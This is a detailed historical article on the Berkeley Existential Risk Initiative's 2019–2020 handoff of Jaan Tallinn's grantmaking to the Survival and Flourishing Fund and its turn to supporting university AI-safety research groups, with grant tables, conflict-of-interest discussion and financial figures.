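# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's move from grantmaking to supporting university research, 2019–2020

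## What BERI did before 2019

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is an American charity that helps people working to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher, founded it in Berkeley, California, in 2017. In its early years, BERI supplied university research groups with staff and services. It also gave away money, much of it from a single donor, Jaan Tallinn. In 2019 it began to hand its grantmaking over to others, and in 2020 it chose to focus on its university work.

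Critch earned a doctorate in mathematics at UC Berkeley and worked as an algorithmic trader at Jane Street Capital, according to the biography published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which later took over grantmaking from BERI. He also helped found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clearer thinking, and was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that does mathematical research on AI safety. Both organisations later received BERI grants. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and then became one of the main private funders of work on existential risk.

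BERI's early partners were three university groups. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at UC Berkeley in 2016, studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control and in line with human values. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked on AI and other large questions about humanity's long-term prospects. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studies a wider range of subjects, including engineered diseases and biodiversity loss. BERI's collaboration with CHAI was the first of the three and for some time the only one with much activity.

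### An engineer or $100,000

BERI had two roles, both meant to help researchers. Through general grantmaking, it chose outside organisations to fund across a whole field. Through operations support, it gave groups practical help, such as hiring, purchasing and administration, rather than cash.

If a research group wants an engineer, a grantmaker can send it $100,000. The grantmaker first has to make the hard decision that this group is a better use of the money than any other in the field. The group then hires someone under its university's rules or, if the terms allow, spends the money on something else. Under operations support, BERI hires and pays the engineer to work on the group's problems, and the group receives no money. BERI therefore has to know what that particular group needs and be a competent employer.

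In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended a $250,000 grant to BERI to hire machine learning engineers for its collaboration with CHAI. BERI uses "collaboration" to mean a standing arrangement to support a group. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2019), professors and students had convinced Open Philanthropy that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering help.

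### Support came first

BERI's earliest funders were paying for its services to researchers. In March 2017, a month after BERI's incorporation, the Long-Term Future Fund gave it $14,838. The fund, then managed by Nick Beckstead, pools small donations from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), the note explaining the grant, describes BERI as a new body offering researchers administrative and technical help and expert consultations. BERI stood outside any university so that it could serve several organisations and move faster than a university could. The note does not mention BERI making grants.

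Critch had asked for $50,000. The $14,838 was all the money in the fund, and Beckstead covered the rest from two other sources. His reasoning was fairly informal. He thought the idea made sense, he knew Critch and trusted him to carry it out, and he could check in a year or two how helpful it had been. He did little to check whether someone else would have paid.

The next grant was much larger. BERI (2017) asked Open Philanthropy for $403,890 to cover a year and a half, with $162,490 for core staff and $241,400 for contractors who would work with CHAI. It also requested another $245,810 as a "stretch" goal. In July, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890, without the stretch funding. When BERI applied, it had about $50,000 available, including a $5,000 loan that it had to repay that year. Its staff were a volunteer executive director, two part-timers and a few contractors. Critch,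 who already had a full-time research job, wanted to spend at most a day a week on BERI.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017), academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative services, so even a research centre at a rich university might need a small charity to hire people for it. The proposal gives two examples. CHAI arranged its first workshop at short notice and outside working hours, when Berkeley's own staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator. A student, Smitha Milli, had been looking after CHAI's website, and she could go back to research once BERI lent the centre a web developer, who usually made changes the same day. BERI chose these testimonials for a funding request, so they show little more than that the help was welcome.

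Beyond websites, BERI wanted a machine learning engineer to reproduce published results and turn CHAI's theoretical algorithms into working code, a typesetter for papers, a Python developer, an illustrator, and a generalist for odd jobs such as finding ergonomic desks. One reason for using contractors was that young academics advance by publishing papers, so they have little incentive to spend months on polished software, whereas a contractor who hopes to work in industry can show the software to an employer. BERI could also try several people on short projects, typically for two months, before committing to one, which a university cannot easily do.

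BERI acknowledged that its results would be hard to measure. Much of its work would depend on what researchers needed, and it proposed to treat their satisfaction as a rough proxy for success. It also planned to record requests, contractors' hours and perhaps the hours it saved researchers, and to share these figures with funders in confidence. This approach was understandable for a tiny organisation, but it gave outsiders little information with which to judge its work.

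Grantmaking was a small part of BERI's original design. The proposal promises administrative, logistical and technical help and "occasionally financial support", and it mentions grants for visiting researchers among the things BERI might offer with more funding. Within a few months of the July grant, BERI was providing financial support more than occasionally.

### How the grants programme grew

BERI announced a grants programme on 25 September 2017, with $100,000 each for MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies that Tallinn had helped to found. The dates and sums come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a secondary source that Issa Rice compiled largely from BERI's own blog and activity updates. These are the grants to organisations that Rice lists before the timeline breaks off in April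 2018:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose, where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | |
| September 2017 | FLI | $100,000 | |
| October 2017 | FLI | $50,000 | |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Gift to its year-end fundraiser |
| December 2017 | CFAR | $100,000 | |
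| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | Development of LessWrong 2.0, a discussion website |
| February or March 2018 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $5,000 | Symposium on AI and society |

The grants totalled $1,375,000, of which CFAR received $1 million. None of the money went to CHAI, FHI or CSER. The programme was general grantmaking, and most of the recipients were independent non-profits that had no university bureaucracy to get around.

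Tallinn's donation of about $5 million to the grants programme in December 2017 made giving on this scale possible. It was roughly twelve times the Open Philanthropy grant that had paid for BERI's staff and its work with CHAI. Other documents are consistent with Rice's account, though they do not confirm every figure. MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) names BERI among the largest donors to a fundraiser that brought in $2.5 million, but does not give the amount. BERI's tax filing for 2017, as summarised in Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, shows revenue of $8.28 million and spending of $669,000, as would be expected after a very large gift late in the year. If BERI paid all its 2017 grants before the end of December, they made up about 70 per cent of the year's spending, though it had been making grants for barely three months.

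It is unclear how BERI planned to fund its early grants to MIRI and FLI. It promised them the money in September, three months before the $5 million arrived, and the Open Philanthropy grant was for other things. The known donations of 2017 (Tallinn's, Open Philanthropy's, the first $50,000, and two unrestricted gifts of $100,000) also fall more than $2.5 million short of that year's revenue. An earlier gift from Tallinn would explain both, but this is a guess. According to the wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, he had given BERI over $7 million by July 2022, a total large enough to include such a gift.

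Critch had co-founded the organisation that received most of the listed money and had worked at another of the recipients. BERI's later notice about the end of the programme, quoted in the forum post *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, calls him "instrumental" in making the grants that Tallinn funded, but that does not show how BERI reached its decisions on CFAR or MIRI. The field was small and its members knew one another, so any well-informed grantmaker would have had similar ties, but donors like a second person to review decisions in such situations.

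BERI added some structure in January 2018 by incorporating a separate charity, the BERI Support Fund, to make grants in support of its mission. Rice writes that the fund created more oversight of grantmaking, but adds "how?" in brackets. The fund's legal form is a partial answer at best. According to Siviq, it is a Type I supporting organisation, which in American tax law means that the charity it supports supervises or controls it. The fund took in about $1.5 million in 2018 and spent less than $4,000.

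### The competition for individuals

In 2018 BERI also opened its grantmaking to individuals. It set aside $750,000 for "Project Grants" and invited people in any country to apply by 30 June with projects that would improve humanity's long-term prospects.

The size of a grant depended on how much time the applicant would spend on the project. Someone working full time could receive up to $300,000 a year, including at most $150,000 in salary, and both limits fell in proportion for part-time work. Someone working two days a week, or 40 per cent, could receive up to $120,000 a year, including at most $60,000 in salary. Applicants with jobs needed their employer's written agreement to a cut in hours. BERI evidently hoped to give talented people some time away from their other work.

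An anonymous committee of at least three people would rank the projects and fund them from the top down until the money ran out. At least 21 per cent of its members had to come from outside BERI, which on a committee of three means one person. BERI also reserved the right to ask for its money back if a grantee made no strong effort and learned nothing of much value from failing. A forum commenter objected that such grants are meant to make people secure enough to take on risky projects, and that the possibility of having to repay the money a year later could defeat that purpose. In a reply that seems reasonable, BERI kept the rule but said that it expected several projects to fail, thought repayment quite unlikely, and would agree on regular check-ins with anyone who was nervous.

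Grantable's *Project Grants Program*, an entry in a directory of funders, records the results. BERI received 55 applications and made 18 awards of $1,900 to $150,000, averaging about $44,000. The total was $799,465, somewhat over the budget. The committee spent about 77 hours reviewing applications, or less than an hour and a half on each, and its decisions also had to pass a second committee and the board. One of the listed criteria was what would happen if BERI did not fund the project, a counterfactual question that is hard to answer in that time.

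The call allowed a winner to leave part of the grant with BERI, which would use it to reimburse the project's expenses or pay contractors to help. BERI could thus combine its grantmaking with its operations work, since that part of the award was effectively operations support for one person instead of a laboratory.

BERI spent $3.84 million in 2018, nearly six times the 2017 figure. This was more than double its 2018 revenue of $1.67 million, so it drew largely on money collected the year before. The competition and the listed grants from early 2018 account for a little under half of the 2018 spending. The rest would include support for the university groups and any grants made to organisations after Rice's timeline ends.

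One of the few outside opinions of BERI's work available to donors was the yearly review of AI safety organisations by Larks, a pseudonymous writer who compares each group's research with its budget to help readers decide where to give. The 2018 edition originally included a section on BERI. Larks reluctantly removed it at BERI's request and withdrew any suggestion that BERI might be a good place to donate. Larks did not say why BERI had asked.

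## The transfer of Tallinn's grantmaking to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

BERI was still making large grants in the spring of 2019. On 1 April, MIRI (2019) announced that it had received $600,000 from BERI, six times as much as either of BERI's known grants to it in 2017. MIRI already counted BERI among its largest funders of the past few years. Less than five months after MIRI's announcement, BERI announced that it would stop this kind of grantmaking.

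Griffes (2019) quoted the main passages of the notice in an EA Forum post, *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, on 27 August. BERI planned to stop helping distribute Tallinn's donations to charities with US 501(c)(3) tax status and to pass that work to "one or more other teams and/or processes" separate from BERI. Critch would oversee the transfer and would probably go on advising Tallinn independently. BERI understood that Tallinn would keep funding work on existential risk through other grantmakers.

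BERI would continue to make grants to individuals as part of its collaborations, but it had not decided when or whether to ask Tallinn to fund another open competition like the one in 2018. Someone working with CHAI might therefore still get a grant from BERI, while a charity such as CFAR would have to seek funding elsewhere.

The quoted passages do not name a successor. On 9 September Griffes added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) seemed to be running some of Tallinn's grantmaking to organisations.

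### SFF's first two rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI's Organizational Grants Program, which Tallinn had funded. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects applications and arranges for people to evaluate them so that donors can decide where to give. It also has some money of its own in a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that holds the money and makes grants from it on the advice of named people.

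The first round, in the third quarter of 2019, gave $880,000 to six organisations. The careers advice charity 80,000 Hours received $280,000, LessWrong $260,000, FLI $130,000, CFAR $110,000, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute $60,000 and CSER $40,000. More than half of the money, $500,000, went to FLI, CFAR and LessWrong, which BERI had previously supported.

SFF then opened a round to written applications, due by 4 October, and planned to give away $1 million to $2 million. Only charities could receive the money, largely because paying individuals is more complicated legally and practically. A project without charitable status needed fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives and administers the money for it. University researchers could probably apply too, since American universities are generally charities. When asked about this, Critch said it seemed fine.

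BERI had not decided whether to hold another competition, so people working alone had lost an obvious place to apply. Some got around the rule by receiving grants through institutions. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, received $20,000 through the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. In the next round, Griffes himself received $30,000 through Johns Hopkins University towards a master's degree in mental health.

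SFF chose the recipients by a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". According to SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), six evaluators, called Recommenders, advised two Funders, Tallinn and SFF itself. For each applicant, a Recommender draws a curve estimating how much good an extra dollar would do. The curve normally falls as the grant grows, since the first $50,000 might pay for a small charity's only researcher and the next $50,000 for something less urgent. The Funders specify similar curves for the Recommenders, which determine how much weight each Recommender carries. A spreadsheet simulates many ways the Funders could delegate their money and turns the results into suggested grants, which the Funders can adjust. The design favours a charity that one Recommender is excited about over one that everyone finds acceptable. Any Recommender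 can veto the group's endorsement of a grant, but a Funder can still make the grant.

The round recommended $2.01 million for 20 recipients, just over the planned maximum. These are the ones that received $100,000 or more:

| Recipient | Main work | From SFF | From Tallinn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity Research Institute | Research on ageing | $160,000 | $140,000 | $300,000 |
| Ought | AI tools to help people reason | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
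| CFAR | Rationality workshops | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Median Group | Research on AI and other risks | $50,000 | $120,000 | $170,000 |
| Topos Institute | Applied mathematics | | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | Food supply after a catastrophe | $10,000 | $130,000 | $140,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Careers advice | $40,000 | $70,000 | $110,000 |
| AI Impacts | Forecasts of AI progress | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
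| Optimizing Awakening and Kindness | Meditation | $100,000 | | $100,000 |

Smaller sums went to groups working on charter cities and environmental law. SFF's grants were more varied than BERI's known grants to organisations. One reason is surely that SFF invited applications, but a method that rewards one person's enthusiasm would probably also produce some unusual choices.

Tallinn gave more than half of the money, $1.09 million, directly, and SFF supplied the other $920,000. At BERI, he had given the grants programme about $5 million in a single donation, whereas he could now see the recommendations before paying for most of the grants. SFF therefore took over the work of finding and comparing charities without holding all the money.

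By the end of the year, SFF had committed $1.8 million of its original sum of roughly $2 million over the two rounds, leaving little of its own money uncommitted. The arrangement therefore depended on Tallinn giving more, as BERI had expected him to. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he made a concrete commitment covering 2020 to 2024.

The published list may omit some of Tallinn's grants, because any grant he made despite a Recommender's veto would not appear there. SFF promised to publish all its own grants on its website, whether or not the group had endorsed them, but the announcement contains no such promise about Tallinn's.

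### BERI's last year of general grantmaking

Larks dropped the section on BERI from the 2018 review but included one in 2019. According to the 2019 review, BERI made $1,615,933 in grants between December 2018 and November 2019, mainly to large organisations working on existential risk. The largest was $600,000 to MIRI.

Larks's total cannot include the grant that started SFF, which was larger than all the others combined. If both figures are right, BERI gave away about $3.6 million in those twelve months, more than half of it to SFF, its successor. Anyone using the total to judge how fast BERI was winding down its grants would miss the largest payment.

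Larks offered no opinion on whether SFF would spend the money better. The review showed where SFF's money had gone, but a conflict of interest prevented Larks from evaluating the grants. BERI had told Larks that it was not seeking donations from the public.

It is a little unclear when BERI's general grantmaking ended. MIRI thanked BERI for another $300,000 in its *April 2020 newsletter* (2020), about eight months after the notice. SFF's list for the first half of 2020 shows $280,000 from Tallinn and $20,000 from SFF for MIRI, also a total of $300,000. MIRI may have credited the old funder, or BERI may have handled the payment. BERI could also have made a separate grant, but the matching sums make this less likely.

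### Why BERI gave it up

In the passages that Griffes quotes, BERI describes its plans without giving a reason for them. SFF gives no reason either in its short founding history. The annual reports on BERI's *Transparency* page begin with 2020, so none covers the year of the transfer. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what BERI did before and afterwards.

BERI may have wanted to return to its original purpose. The Long-Term Future Fund had backed it in 2017 as a provider of practical help to researchers, and deciding whether CFAR should have a permanent venue is a very different job. BERI did concentrate on support for universities the following year, and it kept the individual grants closest to this work. But if it had already decided by August 2019 to become purely a support organisation, it is odd that it left open the possibility of another competition for individuals, which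 would have been general grantmaking on a smaller scale.

BERI may also have wanted to end its dual role as a distributor of Tallinn's money and a charity that needed funding itself. A grantmaker that also provides services has an incentive to rate its own services highly. Once another body was evaluating applications, BERI could apply for funding and be compared with other applicants. It received money through SFF's rounds from 2020, but this is weak evidence of what anyone intended in 2019.

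Another possible reason for the change is the S-process, which Critch helped develop. BERI's 2018 competition had relied on a committee's ranking, whereas the new method let donors trust different evaluators to different degrees. It could also serve several donors at once, and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, joined Tallinn as a Funder in 2020. The reference to "processes" in BERI's notice suggests that someone was already considering a new method. But BERI could presumably have used the S-process too, so a better method explains the change in how Tallinn gave more easily than it explains BERI's departure from grantmaking.

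These motives are compatible, and a wish to concentrate on support was probably at least part of the reason. There is not enough evidence to say which motive came first or who pressed for the change.

### Critch on both sides

BERI had said that the new grantmakers would be separate from it. But Larks's 2019 review described SFF as "currently advised by the same team who run BERI", and elsewhere as advised by BERI's board members. By this account, Tallinn's grantmaking had moved to a new institution but still involved largely the same people.

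The description was still in Larks's 2021 review, and Sawyer Bernath, who had run BERI since 2020, objected to it in a comment. SFF's website listed two advisers, Critch and Eric Rogstad, a software engineer. BERI's board consisted of Critch, Bernath and a third member, who had replaced Rogstad earlier that year, so only Critch was in both groups. Bernath had never taken part in SFF's operations or evaluations, and thought that doing so would be a major conflict of interest because BERI received a lot of money through SFF's rounds.

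Larks accepted that the text was out of date and changed it. The original account was probably accurate, or close to it, in 2019. Rogstad was on BERI's board until 2021, so for some time both of SFF's advisers were also BERI directors. Bernath's correction does not show that the two organizations were well separated when the transfer happened.

Bernath's reasoning also applies to Critch and Rogstad. Critch advised SFF while serving as a director of a charity that received money through it. Rogstad was in the same position before leaving BERI's board. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists him as a Recommender for the second half of 2020, when BERI was awarded $247,000 of Tallinn's money in that round. Much of the problem would disappear if Rogstad stood aside when the group considered BERI, but Bernath's comment does not mention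 whether SFF had a rule about this.

The process had some safeguards. The first open round had six Recommenders, and two of the five who agreed to be named, Alex Zhu and Oliver Habryka, helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate grantmaker. Neither Critch nor Rogstad could decide alone where the money went. Tallinn controlled his own share, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation held SFF's.

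The protection provided by the other Recommenders depends on the weights that the Funders gave them, which the announcement does not include. Because the S-process favours charities that one person strongly supports, a Recommender with a close tie to a charity could also help it considerably without persuading the others. CFAR, which Critch had co-founded, received $200,000 in that round. CFAR was well known and had support from other funders, so the grant is not evidence of favouritism. However, the transfer had not removed the kind of personal connection that existed when Critch helped make Tallinn's grants at BERI.

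## The turn to operations support and the arguments about it

Bernath succeeded Critch as head of BERI in 2020, though Critch stayed on the board. Critch had never wanted to spend more than a day a week on BERI, which was little time for running an organisation that researchers were supposed to turn to for quick help.

By January, about five months after the notice that it would stop distributing Tallinn's donations to charities, BERI was planning to take on more university work. Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 in general support that month to help it establish new collaborations.

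### New collaborators

On 6 May Bernath, who posts on the EA Forum as sawyer, invited applications in *BERI seeking new collaborators* (2020). Any university research group or individual academic with a "long-termist" project, meaning one aimed at improving the distant future, could now apply for the free services BERI gave its three early partners. Bernath mentioned the pandemic as a reason to try new ways of getting things done.

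According to the post, BERI had provided over $1 million in support to university groups since 2017. BERI had spent several times that in 2018 alone, so if the figure is roughly right, most of its money had gone to other things.

By December BERI had six trial collaborations, which were provisional arrangements with newly accepted groups. Two were with laboratories, Philip Thomas's Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Anca Dragan's InterACT at Berkeley, which studies how people and robots interact. Two were with pairs of researchers at Cornell, Meir Friedenberg with Joseph Halpern and Baobao Zhang with Sarah Kreps. The last two were with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and Yale Effective Altruism, which wanted support for discussion groups on existential risk.

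Some of these people already had ties to BERI's partners. Dragan had written papers with CHAI researchers, and Zhang was an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of FHI at Oxford. Open calls in a small field tend to attract people with existing connections. But a student society and a pair of Cornell academics were very different clients from CHAI, and BERI would have to find out what each of them needed.

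As in 2017, BERI's main reason for this work was that universities are slow. On its home page, BERI mentions things that are "difficult or impossible" for groups to do through their own administrations. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (2022), Bernath gave examples such as hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying a contractor in another country and keeping up a monthly software subscription. Bernath also thought the help was good for morale, because researchers could get on with projects they cared about. Many of the services are mundane, and the list in elizabethcooper and sawyer (2023), *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, includes equipment, food and an Uber account.

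BERI also hoped, according to its home page, that helping many groups at once would let it find and solve problems that several of them shared, which would help the field coordinate. Once BERI knows how to pay a contractor in Germany for one group, it can presumably do the same for the next at little extra cost. But quick, personal service gets harder with more clients, and the six trials took BERI from three university partners to nine.

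### How support worked at Oxford

GovAI studies how governments, companies and international institutions should handle advanced AI. In 2020 it had nine core researchers under its director, the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 for GovAI "via" BERI, which GovAI intended to spend on visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates the grant to 2020.

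The arrangement split up work that a single institution would often do by itself:

1. GovAI decided what help it wanted and put a proposal to Open Philanthropy.
2. A committee at Open Philanthropy reviewed the proposal, and its members' combined judgements set the amount.
3. The money went to BERI, outside Oxford's administration.
4. BERI hired Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, along with a small team to support their research.
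5. Trager and Barnhart worked with GovAI as Visiting Senior Research Fellows.

Open Philanthropy's page does not name the visitors, but GovAI's annual report for 2020 records the arrival of Trager and Barnhart, and of Eoghan Stafford as a Visiting Researcher. These arrivals match the two senior researchers and the postdoc in the grant. BERI also listed Trager and Barnhart among its hires when it appealed for donations that year. The grant therefore very likely paid for them.

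BERI employed Trager and Barnhart, but GovAI probably did not need its help to find them. Trager, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Barnhart, from the University of California, San Diego, had recently written an article with Dafoe on women's suffrage and peace between democracies. Having BERI employ them may have been particularly useful for an English university group bringing in two American academics, though neither Open Philanthropy nor GovAI explains why the money went through BERI.

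GovAI's annual report acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy, FLI and the European Research Council but does not mention BERI, which was also involved. Larks wrote in 2020 that BERI was fairly relaxed about getting credit and that some of the work it supported would not acknowledge it. This attitude is generous, but it makes BERI's effect hard to trace.

BERI worked in much the same way at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 over two years for its work with CHAI, including a year's funding for machine learning researchers BERI would hire. In 2020 BERI employed two research engineers to work alongside CHAI's staff. Its appeal for donations also listed $250,000 for contract researchers and research assistants, and $170,000 for other help, such as copy editors, graphic designers and productivity coaches. Some of the research help went to independent groups, so BERI did not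 work only with universities even after its change of focus.

### Larks's case for BERI

By December 2020 BERI wanted donations from the public, which it had not sought the year before, and Larks gave it a favourable review.

Larks's usual comparison of research with budget does not work well for BERI, which mostly helps other people write papers and often goes unmentioned in them. Larks instead argued from BERI's strategy:

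- The field needs a connection to mainstream academia, and university groups provide it.
- These groups risk being inefficient, because they depend on a central university and because their academics are fairly independent.
- An outside charity can help them in a targeted way.

The first of these premises rests on Larks's view that progress in AI safety depends on persuading AI researchers, mainly through good technical work, and that governments will not adopt useful policies until the experts broadly agree. University groups are well placed to persuade researchers. Larks thought CHAI engaged with academia better than many other organisations, especially with cutting-edge researchers who did not work on safety, but some of CHAI's research had little to do with existential risk. A donor who expects companies such as DeepMind to do most of the important safety work would have less reason to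 care about universities.

The claim about inefficiency combines two problems, slow university administration and professors' preference for work unrelated to existential risk, and BERI is much better suited to the first. It can sign a contract itself when a university would take months to approve one. But if a professor prefers to work on something unrelated to existential risk, a research assistant from BERI may help the professor do more of it. BERI can choose which groups to work with and which requests to pay for, but Critch had set it up to respond to what researchers asked for, so it may find it awkward to tell a professor that a project is irrelevant to existential risk.

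How much more targeted a gift through BERI is depends on what the donor would otherwise do. BERI let donors restrict gifts to its collaborations with FHI, CSER and CHAI, but a donor could also give to one of these groups directly. A large funder can also attach a purpose to a direct grant, as Open Philanthropy did when it paid for BERI to hire engineers. Unlike an unrestricted gift, money given through BERI has to be spent on a particular person or purchase. BERI has a smaller advantage over a well-designed restricted grant, mostly that it can spend the money faster.

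Larks wrote the final verdict in rot13, a code that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. In it, Larks called BERI "very interesting" and "very promising". Larks thought BERI could give academic research a significant boost while keeping "a focus on the mission that might be lost with direct grants", and would "probably" donate.

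Larks's one stated concern was that BERI was "something of a one-man operation". Larks knew Critch, BERI's previous head, well but knew very little about Bernath. The concern was reasonable, since BERI spent about $3 million that year and had just tripled its list of university partners. The quality of a service run mostly by one person can change quickly when that person leaves or is overworked. Larks was also relying partly on personal knowledge of Critch that most donors did not have.

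In the same coded passage, Larks did not treat BERI as a replacement for direct giving. Larks also planned a "significant" donation to CHAI, despite worrying that academic institutions get distracted, and noted that a gift to BERI would indirectly support CSER, FHI and CHAI. Larks had been quite harsh about CSER in earlier years for work that was not very relevant, although its focus now seemed better. A donor who admired CHAI but still had doubts about CSER would therefore need to restrict a gift to BERI or give to CHAI directly.

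Larks's 2021 review is a poor guide to whether this judgement lasted, and any praise or criticism of BERI in it deserves less weight than the 2020 verdict. Larks had acquired many conflicts of interest that year, could not disclose them all, and told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation reviewed.

The 2021 review does add some evidence that a university can get in its researchers' way. Oxford had apparently banned FHI from fundraising, though Larks did not know why. GovAI had left the university, partly so that Dafoe could take a job at DeepMind and partly to gain more operational independence. But GovAI's departure shows that a group can solve the problem by leaving, and that BERI's help had not removed the wish for independence. Larks thought the one possible downside for GovAI was losing Oxford's prestige. BERI's approach makes most sense for groups that want to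 keep that prestige and can put up with the remaining bureaucracy.

### Whether BERI's money adds anything

A commenter on the 2020 review made a stronger claim than Larks had. By the commenter's count, only four of the 17 organisations reviewed were publicly asking for donations, and of those, only BERI supported researchers at top universities. The commenter suggested that FHI, CHAI and CSER were not asking because direct gifts might replace money from the university or other donors, or come with limits on spending. If so, giving through BERI was the only way to increase their funding.

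Suppose CHAI expects $50,000 from another funder, but after you give CHAI $50,000, that funder gives its money to someone else. CHAI has gained nothing. If Berkeley instead lets CHAI spend your gift on salaries but not on contractors, CHAI still has an extra $50,000, though it may be less useful. Such limits are a good reason to prefer BERI for some purposes, but they do not show that direct gifts add no money.

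The commenter was also guessing at why the groups had not asked. Larks had a simpler explanation for FHI, that it seemed to be more short of talented people than of money. FHI later told Larks that it would still appreciate donations but could not share the financial information Larks had requested.

A CSER employee replied that BERI was a good choice but that FHI, CHAI and CSER, like any academic groups, were always open to donations, and explained how to give to each. CHAI's donation page was broken at the time, so card donors had to phone the university's gift office. This gives some support to BERI's complaint about university administration.

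This answers the suggestion that the groups did not want direct gifts, but not the point about displacement, because a group can gratefully accept a donation that causes another donor to give less. Settling that point would require knowing how the university and the other funders set their contributions. A funder that tops a group up to a fixed budget will reduce its grant when someone else gives. One that covers about half of a group's needs, as Larks said Open Philanthropy sometimes did, leaves a gap for other donors to fill.

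Large direct gifts were possible. In December, CHAI (2020) announced that SFF had donated $799,000 to it through the UC Berkeley Foundation. SFF's $247,000 for BERI, announced at the same time, was for BERI's collaboration with CHAI. About three quarters of the combined sum therefore went through the university, despite SFF's close ties to BERI. The donors evidently thought both routes were useful. The gifts do not show how much CHAI would have received from others without them.

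Another outside charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation, did similar work, providing infrastructure and support to FHI. Larks thought it somewhat resembled BERI. It had received support from the EA Meta Fund, another pool of donations from the effective altruism movement. Donors who wanted to avoid Oxford's administration therefore had more than one possible route.

BERI's help can displace spending too. If a group plans to spend $20,000 on a research assistant and BERI hires the assistant instead, the group can spend that $20,000 on the next thing it wants. The group benefits about as much as it would from $20,000 in cash. This weakens Larks's point about targeting, because BERI may pay for work on AI risk while the money it frees goes to something the donor cares about much less.

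The result is different if the university would have refused to hire the assistant, or would have taken so long that the project ended first. BERI then provides something the group's own money could not buy. It therefore helps most when a group has money but cannot use it in time, and adds much less when it pays for something the group could easily have bought. In a 2022 survey, BERI's collaborators said that 35 per cent of the projects it helped would not have happened otherwise, while 54 per cent would have happened with more delay or effort.

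Gifts to BERI can also displace money from its other donors. Open Philanthropy was paying for much of BERI's work with CHAI, and BERI was also receiving money through SFF's process. If small donors gave more, either funder might decide that BERI needed less. The commenter applied this reasoning only to gifts to universities.

Similarly, the full $450,000 GovAI grant should not be counted as money that BERI brought to GovAI. Open Philanthropy had already decided to support the visitors, and without BERI it might have sent the money to Oxford or found another charity to employ them. BERI's counterfactual effect was the difference between what its hiring of Trager and Barnhart made possible and what GovAI would have managed without it. That could have been anything from a few weeks of saved paperwork to the entire visit.

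## What happened to BERI and its funding afterwards

BERI's budget shrank only gradually after it stopped distributing Tallinn's donations. It spent $3.51 million in 2019, $2.80 million in 2020 and $2.45 million in 2021, according to Siviq's copies of its tax filings. Larks's 2020 review, published before the year ended, listed spending of $3.12 million for 2020 and a plan to spend $2.5 million in 2021.

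### Why spending fell so slowly

BERI still made $1.56 million in grants in 2020, more than half of all its spending, although it had announced the end of its work on Tallinn's donations in August 2019. In 2021 its grants fell to $605,000, while its other costs, mostly staff and contractors, rose from $1.25 million to $1.84 million. This increase offset about 60% of the drop in grants.

Most of the 2021 grant money, $531,227, went to Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, a charity in Calabasas, California. According to Siviq's copy of that year's filing, the grant's purpose was "Survival and Flourishing" and the money was for regranting, so someone else would pick the final recipients. BERI was also still administering three of the grants it had awarded to individuals in 2018.

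The grants that Larks and SFF report for the year to November 2019 total about $3.6 million, but BERI's filings show that it spent only $3.51 million in all of 2019, including salaries. Some of the grants may date from December 2018. BERI may also have paid part of SFF's money in 2020, which would help explain the large grants that year, or used the BERI Support Fund, which had about $1.5 million.

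BERI was spending its savings. Its revenue in 2019 was only $861,000, and its net assets fell from $7.6 million at the end of 2017 to $2.0 million at the end of 2020. This is probably why it began asking the public for donations in 2020. The appeal made little difference to the budget. According to CHAI, donors gave just over $46,000 on Giving Tuesday, an annual day of charitable giving. That would have covered about six days of BERI's spending.

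Larger funders then restored BERI's finances:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.86 million | $3.51 million | $2.86 million |
| 2020 | $1.95 million | $2.80 million | $2.00 million |
| 2021 | $2.80 million | $2.45 million | $2.37 million |
| 2022 | $6.86 million | $3.43 million | $5.80 million |
| 2023 | $7.27 million | $6.95 million | $6.12 million |
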